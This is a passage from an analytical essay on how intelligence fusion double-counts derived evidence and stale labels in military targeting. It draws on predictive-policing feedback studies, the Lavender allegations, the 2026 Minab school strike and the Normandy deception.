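Suppose that in the weapons-store example nobody intercepts a call or runs the classifier. The informant's report is the only evidence, and it raises the probability from 5% to 17%. An analyst adds the building to a list of places to watch, and the table shows what could happen next.

| What happens | Ratio applied | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The informant reports weapons | 4 | 17% |
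| A model rescores the town and counts "already on a list" as evidence | 3 | 39% |
| A language model puts that score in a summary, and an analyst counts the summary as a report | 3 | 65% |
| A second headquarters receives the analyst's assessment and counts it as confirmation | 3 | 85% |

Nobody has looked at the building since the informant did, but the probability has risen from 17% to almost the 86% that three independent sources would justify. The list entry, the summary and the assessment only repeat the informant's report, so each should have had a likelihood ratio of 1 and left the probability unchanged.

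The model's ratio of 3 could still be accurate on average. Suppose that in its training data, 60 of the 100 buildings recorded as weapons stores were already on a list, compared with 20 of the 100 recorded as ordinary. Being on a list was usually informative because listed buildings often had better evidence behind them than one informant. In this case it adds no information, because the model has already counted the report that put the building on the list.

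Strikes can then make the average wrong. Suppose the air force strikes 100 more listed buildings and records them all as weapons stores without inspecting them. Now 160 of the 200 recorded weapons stores were on a list, and retraining raises the ratio from 3 to 4. The next building to go through the same steps reaches 88%. This would happen even if all 100 buildings had been ordinary homes. If inspectors had recorded them correctly, 60 of 100 weapons stores and 120 of 200 ordinary buildings would have been on a list, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.

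### Feedback in predictive policing

The best-studied loop of this kind is in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime from police records and police then patrol the places it picks. In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the program PredPol to find drug crime. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* explains that they ran the algorithm on the city's 2010 drug-crime reports. Those records were very uneven, with a 200-fold difference in recorded arrests between areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

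For comparison, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health surveys. When simulated police added the crimes they found to the records, the forecasts moved well away from the estimated rate of drug crime and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this result mathematically. In their simplest model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer picks an area at random, in proportion to the number of crimes on record there, and records a crime only if one turns up. The chance that the day ends with a new record from A is:

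[n(A) ÷ (n(A) + n(B))] × λ(A)

Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of past records, and λ(A) is the chance that an officer sent to A finds a crime. The part in square brackets depends only on past records.

If both areas have the same crime rate, area A's share of the records settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting records. With one starting record in each area, every split is equally likely, so the records never show that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer only to the area with the 11% rate.

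Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most past incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Their estimated rates of drug crime were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Police deployed in proportion to those rates would have spent 61% of their time in the first area, but the simulation converged on sending them there 100% of the time.

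Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. If these reports count as much as the crimes police discover, and residents report at the true rate, the paper's formula gives the first area about 66%, which is still above the correct 61% but much closer to it than 100%.

The paper's remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If police spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. The chance of a new record from each area is then proportional to its crime rate. With this change, the simple model settled at about the right split. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol itself fluctuated around the right split. Without the change, its forecasts had varied wildly from run to run.

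The most important difference between target nominations and these simulations is that reusing a designation adds a record without any observation, which makes the distortion worse. In the simplest policing model, every record is a real crime that an officer saw, so the distortion comes only from where officers looked. Reusing a designation is like logging a crime on every visit, whether or not the officer saw one. Discarding some of those records would balance the numbers between areas without making the remaining records true. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail if recorded incidents don't track actual crime.

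Police return to the same area every day, whereas an airstrike usually ends the record for the building it hits, so feedback in targeting has to pass through other buildings and people that resemble the target or have links to it. Militaries also have no good equivalent of residents' calls, because people rarely contact a foreign air force to report that a building is ordinary. Both studies are simulations, so they show what the loop can do under stated rules but not how often it happens in real police departments.

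### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public allegations about training labels in targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Israel also uses a system called the Gospel, or Habsora, which recommends buildings and other structures.

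One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. In the source's view, this made the system more likely to pick out other civilians who used their phones in similar ways. Fortune (2024) repeated the point about civil defence workers but relied on the same interviews, so it does not independently corroborate it.

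Human Rights Watch (2024) raised a similar concern based on a different source, a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which some people in the training data are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. The people labelled positive were those the military suspected of links to a militant group. This method doesn't require anyone to be confirmed as a civilian, so the training data may contain nothing to contradict a wrong label.

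Some features could also spread a wrong label to other people. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander describes a very similar "target machine" and suggests features such as being in a chat group with a known militant. If the "known militant" is actually a civil defence worker, everyone in the group wrongly looks more suspicious. A label can also pass to a phone's next user. Officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes flagged people whose device had once belonged to a Hamas member.

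Less is known about the Gospel, though Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same kind of learning. Its reported target categories include the family homes of suspected militants, so wrongly identifying someone as a militant can also make their family's home a target. According to NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the Israeli military said the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. This is a sensible test of whether software imitates analysts, but a perfect match would also reproduce any mistakes the analysts made.

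There is also some evidence that one system's output became another's input. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person entered a house, and one officer told Abraham that they copied and pasted names into it from the target system's lists. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes this as part of a trend towards machines interacting with other machines. Using a list to decide whom to track is different from counting it as new evidence. But the paper also cites an analyst who thinks that Lavender was meant to be a store of intelligence and that officers may have used it to validate targets, which would be much closer to the loop in the weapons-store example.

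The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF later told the Washington Post that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate.

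The denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". Abraham's sources also contradict the claim about independent examination. They said that they spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to check that the target was male, and did not have to look at the raw intelligence. The public can't determine which account is correct. Even on the military's account, though, an examination is independent only if the analyst goes back to the raw reporting, because an analyst who consults the database may find only the earlier conclusion.

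Abraham's sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually reviewed several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved the system for wide use. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would have had no such affiliation. The true number could be higher, because officers later lowered the rating threshold on days when they ran short of targets. If the staff checked the names against the same files that had supplied the training labels, the 90% figure shows only how often Lavender agreed with those files.

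More recent work mostly examines how the military uses these systems and whether that use is legal. IEMed (2025) says both systems reportedly aid the fusion that produces target profiles. The interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that concluded Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

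Ben Daniel's investigation also helps explain the pressure to lower thresholds. According to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), the investigation reports that, two days into the war, the chief of staff told ministers Israel had struck 1,500 targets, and that Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000.

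It is not publicly known whether the people Lavender marked were later used as training examples. If they were, the system's own mistakes could have added to any errors in the original labels. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### Why strikes seldom correct the labels

Strikes on people rarely correct errors in a loop like this, because a body doesn't show whether the person belonged to an armed group. Suppose a strike kills a civil defence worker at home because of a high rating. The military can confirm the name, the address and the death, and all three will match the nomination, but they don't establish whether the worker was a member.

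Abraham reports that strikes several times hit homes when the intended target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. A record showing only that the bomb hit the right house will make such a strike look like a success.

Strikes on buildings are a little easier to check, since a large explosion can indicate stored weapons, but in Kabul a propane tank probably caused one. A ground force that later searches the site can check much more reliably. Otherwise, corrections depend mostly on journalists and aid groups, who reach few sites. If 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and outsiders prove it in five cases, the military will record an accuracy of 99.5% when the real figure is 90%.

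Even perfect inspection of every strike site would not show how many people with the same features were harmless and never became targets.

People may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Skynet, an American program, searched phone and travel records for people who behaved like terrorist couriers, although its developers had few known couriers to train it on. It gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled and made calls to meet sources. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that some experts considered this a failure, while others, including the NSA, thought the algorithm had worked as designed. It had worked as a search for unusual patterns, but a database entry calling Zaidan a courier would have been false.

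### Ways to break the loop

The easiest remedy is to label every score, list entry and summary as a conclusion and link it to the raw reporting, with the date of information for each report. The label has to stay attached when the data is copied, and an officer who pastes names from one system into another can easily lose it. Labeling also does nothing by itself if the next model still counts the labeled item as independent evidence.

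A stricter rule would calculate each new score from raw reporting alone, excluding derived data. In the weapons-store example, this keeps the probability at 17%. But some raw reporting is unavailable, for instance when a foreign service shares its conclusion but not its source. A reasonable exception would let an earlier designation count once if none of the reports behind it is already in the calculation. If nobody can find out whether any of them is, it is safer to assume that there is overlap.

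Applying the same rule to training data would remove every past nomination that nobody has confirmed. This could leave very few examples, a problem Skynet's developers had with couriers. A model trained on so few might be too weak to use, but adding thousands of unconfirmed labels would make it look stronger without improving it.

Marking and exclusion stop old information from counting twice, but they don't add new information. A third rule could require at least one observation, made after the last designation, that could count against the target. A new photograph of a closed roof would not qualify, because it looks the same whether or not there are weapons underneath. The person interpreting the new observation should also not know about the earlier label, for the reason illustrated by the Kabul video.

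A new observation corrects an estimate much better when earlier conclusions are excluded first. Suppose someone looks inside part of the building and sees only furniture, which is five times as likely if the building holds no weapons as if it does. This lowers the probability of weapons from the correct 17% to 4%. If the estimate starts at the inflated 85%, it falls only to 53%, and the approving officer still sees a building rated more likely than not to hold weapons.

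One officer who defended Lavender told Abraham that there is no time in war to investigate every junior suspect, so the military has to accept some errors. That argument doesn't rule out checking random samples. A few hundred names would be enough for each check, if analysts worked from raw reporting without seeing the ratings and the sample included people below the threshold. The military would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the threshold or the training data.

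## Old and new intelligence in one assessment, and the 2026 Minab school strike

Checking a label against raw reporting can show that it was never justified. A label can also be correct when an analyst enters it and become wrong later, for example when a militia leaves a building and a clinic moves in. Anyone who combines a label with a new intercept therefore needs to know how old the label is.

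### Four dates on one record

A database record about a site has at least four dates. The table gives them for an invented ammunition depot.

| Date | What happened then | Invented depot |
|---|---|---|
| Date of information | Someone observed the fact | May 2012: a satellite photographed crates outside |
| Date of report | An analyst wrote it up | August 2012 |
| Date of entry | Someone typed it into the database | February 2014 |
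| Date of last review | Someone last checked or edited the record | November 2025: an analyst moved the coordinates by a few metres |

If the database has a single field called "updated", each change overwrites the previous date, and the field reads November 2025. To a planner in February 2026, the record looks three months old, but the observation behind it is almost 14 years old. American target folders have a milder version of this problem, because the dates in their headings apply to the folder, not the intelligence in it.

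A site can also need several dates of information, one for each claim about it. Suppose a satellite photographs the depot again on 27 February 2026 and the roof is intact. The photograph supports the claim that the building is still standing, but not that it holds ammunition. An analyst might still write "ammunition depot, confirmed on imagery of 27 February", and most readers would apply the new date to both claims.

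An average age would be just as misleading. If the folder holds the 2012 report and nine fresh photographs of the roof, the average age of its sources is about 1.4 years. The useful figure is the age of the oldest claim that the conclusion requires.

### How fast a label goes out of date

If a fixed share c of sites changes use each year, the chance that a correct label still holds after t years is:

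P(still correct) = (1 − c)^t

If c is 5%, the chance is 95% after one year, 77% after five and 60% after ten. For the depot it is about 49%, but a planner who trusted the "updated" field would calculate 99%.

The 5% rate is an assumption, and large naval bases probably change use much less often. At 0.5% a year, 95% of labels would still be correct after ten years. But on a list of 1,000 such sites, about 49 would have changed use, and nobody would know which ones. The formula also assumes that every label was initially correct and that no site changes back.

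Other kinds of claim need very different rates. The table gives each kind's half-life, the time it takes for half of such claims to stop being true. The first half-life follows from the 5% rate, and the rest are guesses.

| Claim | Assumed half-life | True after a day | True after a year | True after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This site is a naval base | 13.5 years | Over 99% | 95% | 60% |
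| This person lives at this address | 5 years | Over 99% | 87% | 25% |
| This building holds weapons | 1 year | Over 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| This truck is in this yard | 3 hours | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

A single expiry rule, such as rechecking everything older than 30 days, would be needlessly strict for the base and useless for the truck. Intelligence about a person needs at least two expiry periods, because an address can stay correct for years while the person's whereabouts change within the hour. A planner who confuses the two can hit the right house when the target is out, and Israeli officers told Abraham this had happened in Gaza. The reliability of a sighting also doesn't fall steadily with time, since someone seen at home at 10 p.m. is more likely to be there at 10 p.m. the next day than at noon.

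In the weapons-store example, the informant's report had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose that half of all weapons stores move each year and that new ones open elsewhere at the same pace. The ratio then falls to about 2.3 if the informant visited a year ago and to 1.3 if the visit was three years ago. Combining the three-year-old report with a fresh intercept and a fresh image gives a probability of 67%, compared with 86% when all three are fresh. A trained model whose features include the date of information could learn such rates from past cases.

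A review that finds no change makes an old label more likely to be correct only if the reviewer could have noticed a change. Suppose a site's ten-year-old label has a 60% chance of still being correct. If a reviewer who would spot a change 70% of the time looks at the site and finds none, the chance rises to 83%. If reviewers only reread the old file, it stays at 60%, no matter how many of them do so.

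Outdated records had contributed to a mistaken strike decades before the Maven Smart System. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had nominated the building, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that an officer had used an unsuitable method to work out the location from a street address. Databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The officer's error was new, and outdated records kept it from being caught, whereas in Minab an outdated record supplied the target.

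### The strike on 28 February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, an Iranian city about 25 km from the Strait of Hormuz. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name that served children of families close to the Guard or other state institutions, but it also took local children, many from the Baluch minority. The fullest public account of the strike is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, from July 2026.

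The war began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers heard around 9:40 am that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. One father collected his 10-year-old son, leaving two young relatives waiting for their own father, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by Crust News, an outlet openly hostile to the Trump administration, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk striking the base beside the school and concluded that a precision strike had hit the school at about the same time. Iran has no Tomahawks, but President Trump blamed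 Iran in March. After conceding in June that "mistakes are made", he said "I don't think it was us."

The death toll is also in dispute. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, but someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Many reports describe a girls' school, although the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

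### How the school stayed on file as a naval base

The military label had once been correct. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One outer wall still enclosed the whole site, so an analyst who wasn't looking for the fence could have mistaken the school for part of the base.

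Central Command took the coordinates from a database that the DIA maintains. The New York Times reported within two weeks of the strike that the database record still treated the school as part of the Guard compound. This is a simple case of an inherited designation. The date of information must be 2016 or earlier, because anyone looking carefully at a later image would have seen that the school was separate from the compound. The dates of report, entry and last review are not public.

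The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, and that too few other staffs and agencies learned of it. CNN's sources also described a separate tool whose findings never reached the database. All three accounts rely on unnamed people, who could be the same people or have read the same draft, so the accounts may not independently corroborate one another.

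The 2019 note would probably have changed the conclusion on its own, because it recorded the change to the site. A planner with no such note can only estimate the chance that a site has changed from the age of its label. But even a perfect record of everything that went into the nomination would not have included the note, just as the Kabul records could have left out the CIA's late warning about children.

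According to the Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times after the change, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. An image from about 2019 would have been recent enough to show the fence, so if both reports are right, the image's age cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody compared the image with the label, or somebody did and, because of the label, interpreted a walled yard with its own gate as part of a base.

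A school should also have been on the military's No Strike List of protected places. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office, it stopped working to update the list. Bryant has criticized those cuts, and it is unclear whether the updates would have reached a primary school in Minab by February 2026 if the office had kept its staff.

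The school could be found without secret sources. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Ten people spending five minutes on each site could look up 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. They would miss any site without a public listing, but schools usually have one.

### MIDB and MARS

The database at the centre of the case, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, found that it depended heavily on people updating records by hand. Hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems connect to it, so an outdated label can appear in many places at once and look like agreement between them. According to the Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the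 official target database. The Decoder also mentions that target data from Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Only certain defence organisations may change MIDB records, each within its own subject area. This restriction protects the records from careless edits, but it can also prevent the person who notices a new fence from correcting the entry. It is not publicly known whether the 2019 analyst had permission to make a correction or tried to make one.

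The DIA began developing a replacement in 2018, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. Its planned sources include publicly available information, which MIDB lacks and which might have revealed the school. The completion date kept moving:

- In November 2023 the DIA's director expected full operation in 2025, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.
- Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported a delay the following October.
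- The programme's chief, Katherine Bukolt, later gave the date as early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, after which the DIA would retire MIDB.

The war began on 28 February 2026, at about the time MARS was due to replace MIDB. The DIA planned only limited software improvements to MIDB during the transition. That is normal for a system about to be retired, but when a two-year transition takes six years, people have to rely for much longer on a database that receives few improvements.

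MARS might not have fixed the problem. The DIA intended to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records, and GAO found it unclear how the agency would check those changes promptly. Under that system, the analyst could have corrected the Minab record in 2019, but somebody with an old map could also have changed it back. GAO also doubted that the technology of 2020 could validate automated updates in a way that analysts would understand. Automation has improved a great deal since then, but an automatic update still needs a separate date of information. Without one, a nightly process could mark every record as newly updated even when the information in it was old.

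### The warnings about old intelligence

In July 2026, CNN reported that the target-development software had warned its users. Three sources said that senior commanders had received messages that the intelligence behind proposed targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes the report. The commanders put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", a wish not to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The Pentagon referred questions from the New Arab to Central Command, which did not reply.

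If the sources are right, fusion did not completely hide the age of the intelligence at Minab. A check designed for this problem worked, but people with authority overrode it, and better software for tracking dates would not have stopped them.

The published accounts don't say how many targets carried the warning or what it looked like. If most targets carried it, commanders would have known that the list was old but not which sites to recheck. A more useful warning would combine the age of the key claim with the harm an error could cause, so that commanders would recheck a building in a town, with no image since 2019, before a radar on a mountain. But even a crude warning justified requesting one new image of each site, and the law of war obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target.

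Time was short only because the attackers chose the date. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Vetting 1,000 targets in the usual batches of about 20 would have taken 50 requests. But the forces did not have to hit every target that day. Missile launchers and commanders move, so a delay of hours can mean losing them. A naval base that has stood in the same place for over a decade will almost certainly still be there a few days later, though its ships and crews may not be. Planners could have struck the movable targets first and used the extra time to recheck the old fixed ones.

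Central Command reviewed targets before the war, according to the Decoder, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested target vetting. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017.

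### The unreleased investigation

The military knew quickly that it had probably hit the school. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and their findings pointed to American responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, re-examine all the imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

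They suspected a political motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth later fired the DIA's director. But an American official told Cohen that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage because the agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate it. The official has a point, since the DIA was responsible for the database, but an inquiry into blame can take many months, and commanders still using the same database to bomb Iran needed to know immediately what was wrong with it. According to the sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed.

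Reuters (2026) reported in March that the inquiry is a 15-6, an administrative investigation that can lead to disciplinary action. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered it, and a general from outside the command led it and submitted findings in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July some two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds also expected a full report. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month.

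In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It considered the school clearly identifiable and found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News's summary of Bloomberg's account, the report was nearly finished and blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the Pentagon had still not released the report by 26 November.

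### How much Maven contributed

The reported finding about AI seems to contradict what officials said in March. Investigators had by then looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that they suspected ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who collect intelligence and study satellite photographs. They described the Minab base as a deliberate target, probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets.

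Accounts of what the software did on the first day also differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the New York Times report, says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. All three could be loosely describing the same process, since a system that takes known sites from a database, summarises their files and ranks them could be said to "suggest" them.

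The October account should count for more than the March ones because it describes a finished investigation. But the public has only the word "overreliance", which could mean that planners let Maven choose the site, or that they assumed Maven had checked a site that people had chosen years earlier. The second meaning is compatible with everything officials said in March. It would be a failure of fusion, because the planners would have treated the site's place in Maven's ranking as a sign that the record was current, when the ranking had only reused that record.

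Even without Maven, people working from the same database with paper maps could easily have hit the same building, as the Belgrade case suggests. The label, the unread note and the outdated No Strike List were all years old, and a Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would have been on almost any list of first-day targets. Maven most likely contributed speed. When software lets a small staff prepare 1,000 strikes, fewer people look at each file, and rechecking the old ones becomes the slowest part of the job. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily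 create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software can compare old and new images and search the internet far faster than people can. Software could certainly have done this, and it can easily compare images from 2013 and 2016. But in the procedure his sources describe, human reviewers send a site for computer comparison only after they notice an anomaly, and reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to look for one. Running the comparison on every site would remove the need for someone to notice an anomaly first. Lewis thinks militaries rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them.

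## How fusion can lend credibility to enemy deception

The errors behind the Kabul and Minab strikes were the attackers' own. An enemy can also cause errors by planting reports and objects for intelligence services to find.

Suppose the caller in the weapons-store example knows somebody is listening and invents the weapons, hoping to make the attacker waste a missile or to get a rival's house destroyed. The translator notes that the caller sounded rehearsed. An analyst then finds that the call fits the informant's report and the classifier's detection, and so raises the call's credibility grade. The formula uses the full likelihood ratio of 6. The approving officer sees a score of 86% without the translator's note. If the strike is filed as a success, the next call from that phone will count for even more.

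### How much a possible plant weakens a report

Suppose a call like this turns up for 60% of buildings that hold weapons and 10% of those that don't. Its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the enemy planted it, in which case it would turn up either way:

P(call | weapons) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

P(call | no weapons) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

The ratio falls to 0.68 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.4. On its own, the call now raises the probability of weapons from 5% to 11% instead of 24%. Combined with the other two inputs, it raises the probability to 72% instead of 86%.

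The possibility of a plant weakens reports from the best sources most. If an honest call would turn up for only one ordinary building in a thousand, the ratio would be 600, but a 20% chance of a plant cuts it to 3.4. A report with a 20% chance of being planted can't have a ratio above 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), however good the source, so the translator's note may matter more than the source's grade.

An enemy who controls a channel can also keep true reports off it. P(call | weapons) is then only 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

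A trained model can learn this correction only if somebody has recognised planted calls in its training data.

### Several channels at once

An analyst who doubts a report will usually look for a second one. A second report helps if the enemy would have to corrupt each channel separately, but much less if one organisation runs the whole deception. The table starts with a 5% probability of weapons and shows how it changes when one, two or three channels like the phone call report them.

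| Agreeing reports | No deception | A separate 20% chance of a plant in each channel | One 20% chance that the enemy planted all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 43% | 9% |

In the last column, the third report makes the presence of weapons slightly less likely. Without deception, all three channels would report weapons at only 22% of real weapons stores, while planted reports would always agree. Three agreeing reports therefore raise the chance that the enemy planted them from 20% to about 96%.

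A 20% chance is high for any one building. But even at 1%, three agreeing reports give a probability of only 52%, well below the 92% given by a formula that assumes honest sources.

Lineage records help less with deception than with double counting. They would show three reports with different collectors, dates and origins, and those details could all be correct. But the records would not show that all three reports stem from the same enemy plan.

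### The deception before Normandy

In 1944 the Allies wanted Germany to expect their main invasion at the Pas de Calais, even after the landings in Normandy. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a student paper for an American military college, describes how the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to tell the same story. By August 1940 the British controlled every German agent in England. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who worked for Britain out of conviction. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents, each with a full life story.

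Garbo earned his good record with true reports that came too late to use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he posted a letter about a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage and timed it to arrive after the troops had landed. The Germans were sorry about the delay but called his reports "magnificent". A system that weights sources by their accuracy would have rated him highly too.

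The agents also confirmed one another's reports. In late April 1944, Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, opposite the Pas de Calais. The divisions were actually in Wales and Wiltshire. A few days later, a Polish officer codenamed Brutus reported the same move, and German intelligence considered it confirmed. The two men had different nationalities, histories and jobs, but the British controlled both.

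The British were also reading German coded messages, so they could see which stories the Germans believed and adjust the rest to match. This undermines any grading system that treats agreement with existing information as a sign of truth, because the deceivers knew much of that information.

The deception inflated the combined German estimate of Allied strength. In January 1944 German intelligence counted 55 Allied divisions in Britain, when there were 37. By May it counted 79, when there were 52. The total of 79 did not show which divisions were known only from agents and radio traffic.

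Three days after the landings, the Germans received a long message from Garbo arguing that Normandy was a diversion. As Tavares recounts, a German agent in Stockholm whom the British did not control had reached the same conclusion, so the false story by luck gained independent support. On 10 June Hitler cancelled orders that would have sent an armoured division to Normandy.

Sources disagree on how much this changed the battle. MI5 credits the deception with keeping 21 German divisions at the Pas de Calais through July and August. The historian Michael Howard, quoted in The Liberation Trilogy's *A BODYGUARD OF LIES*, thought it might be the most complex and successful deception in the history of war. In *D-Day deception* (2009), Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that other factors mattered at least as much and that the Allies could have won without it. According to HistoryNet, two of her reasons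 are that bombing had wrecked the French transport network, so the German divisions could not have arrived quickly, and that the Germans had expected an attack at the Pas de Calais from the start.

The inflated count of divisions is better evidence about fusion than the course of the battle, because the count was a measurable error in a combined estimate. Barbier's second point also fits the calculation. A false report can help a deception by making analysts surer of a mistake they have already made, even if it doesn't change what they believe.

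Some parts of the deception failed. German pilots discovered and avoided almost all the fake airfields, according to Ricklefs in *Fortitude South*. False radio traffic in Scotland suggested an invasion of Norway, but some of the German listening units it was meant for had moved to Finland to work against the Soviet Union. The dummy tanks described in popular accounts probably mattered much less than the agents, since few German aircraft got through to photograph the tanks.

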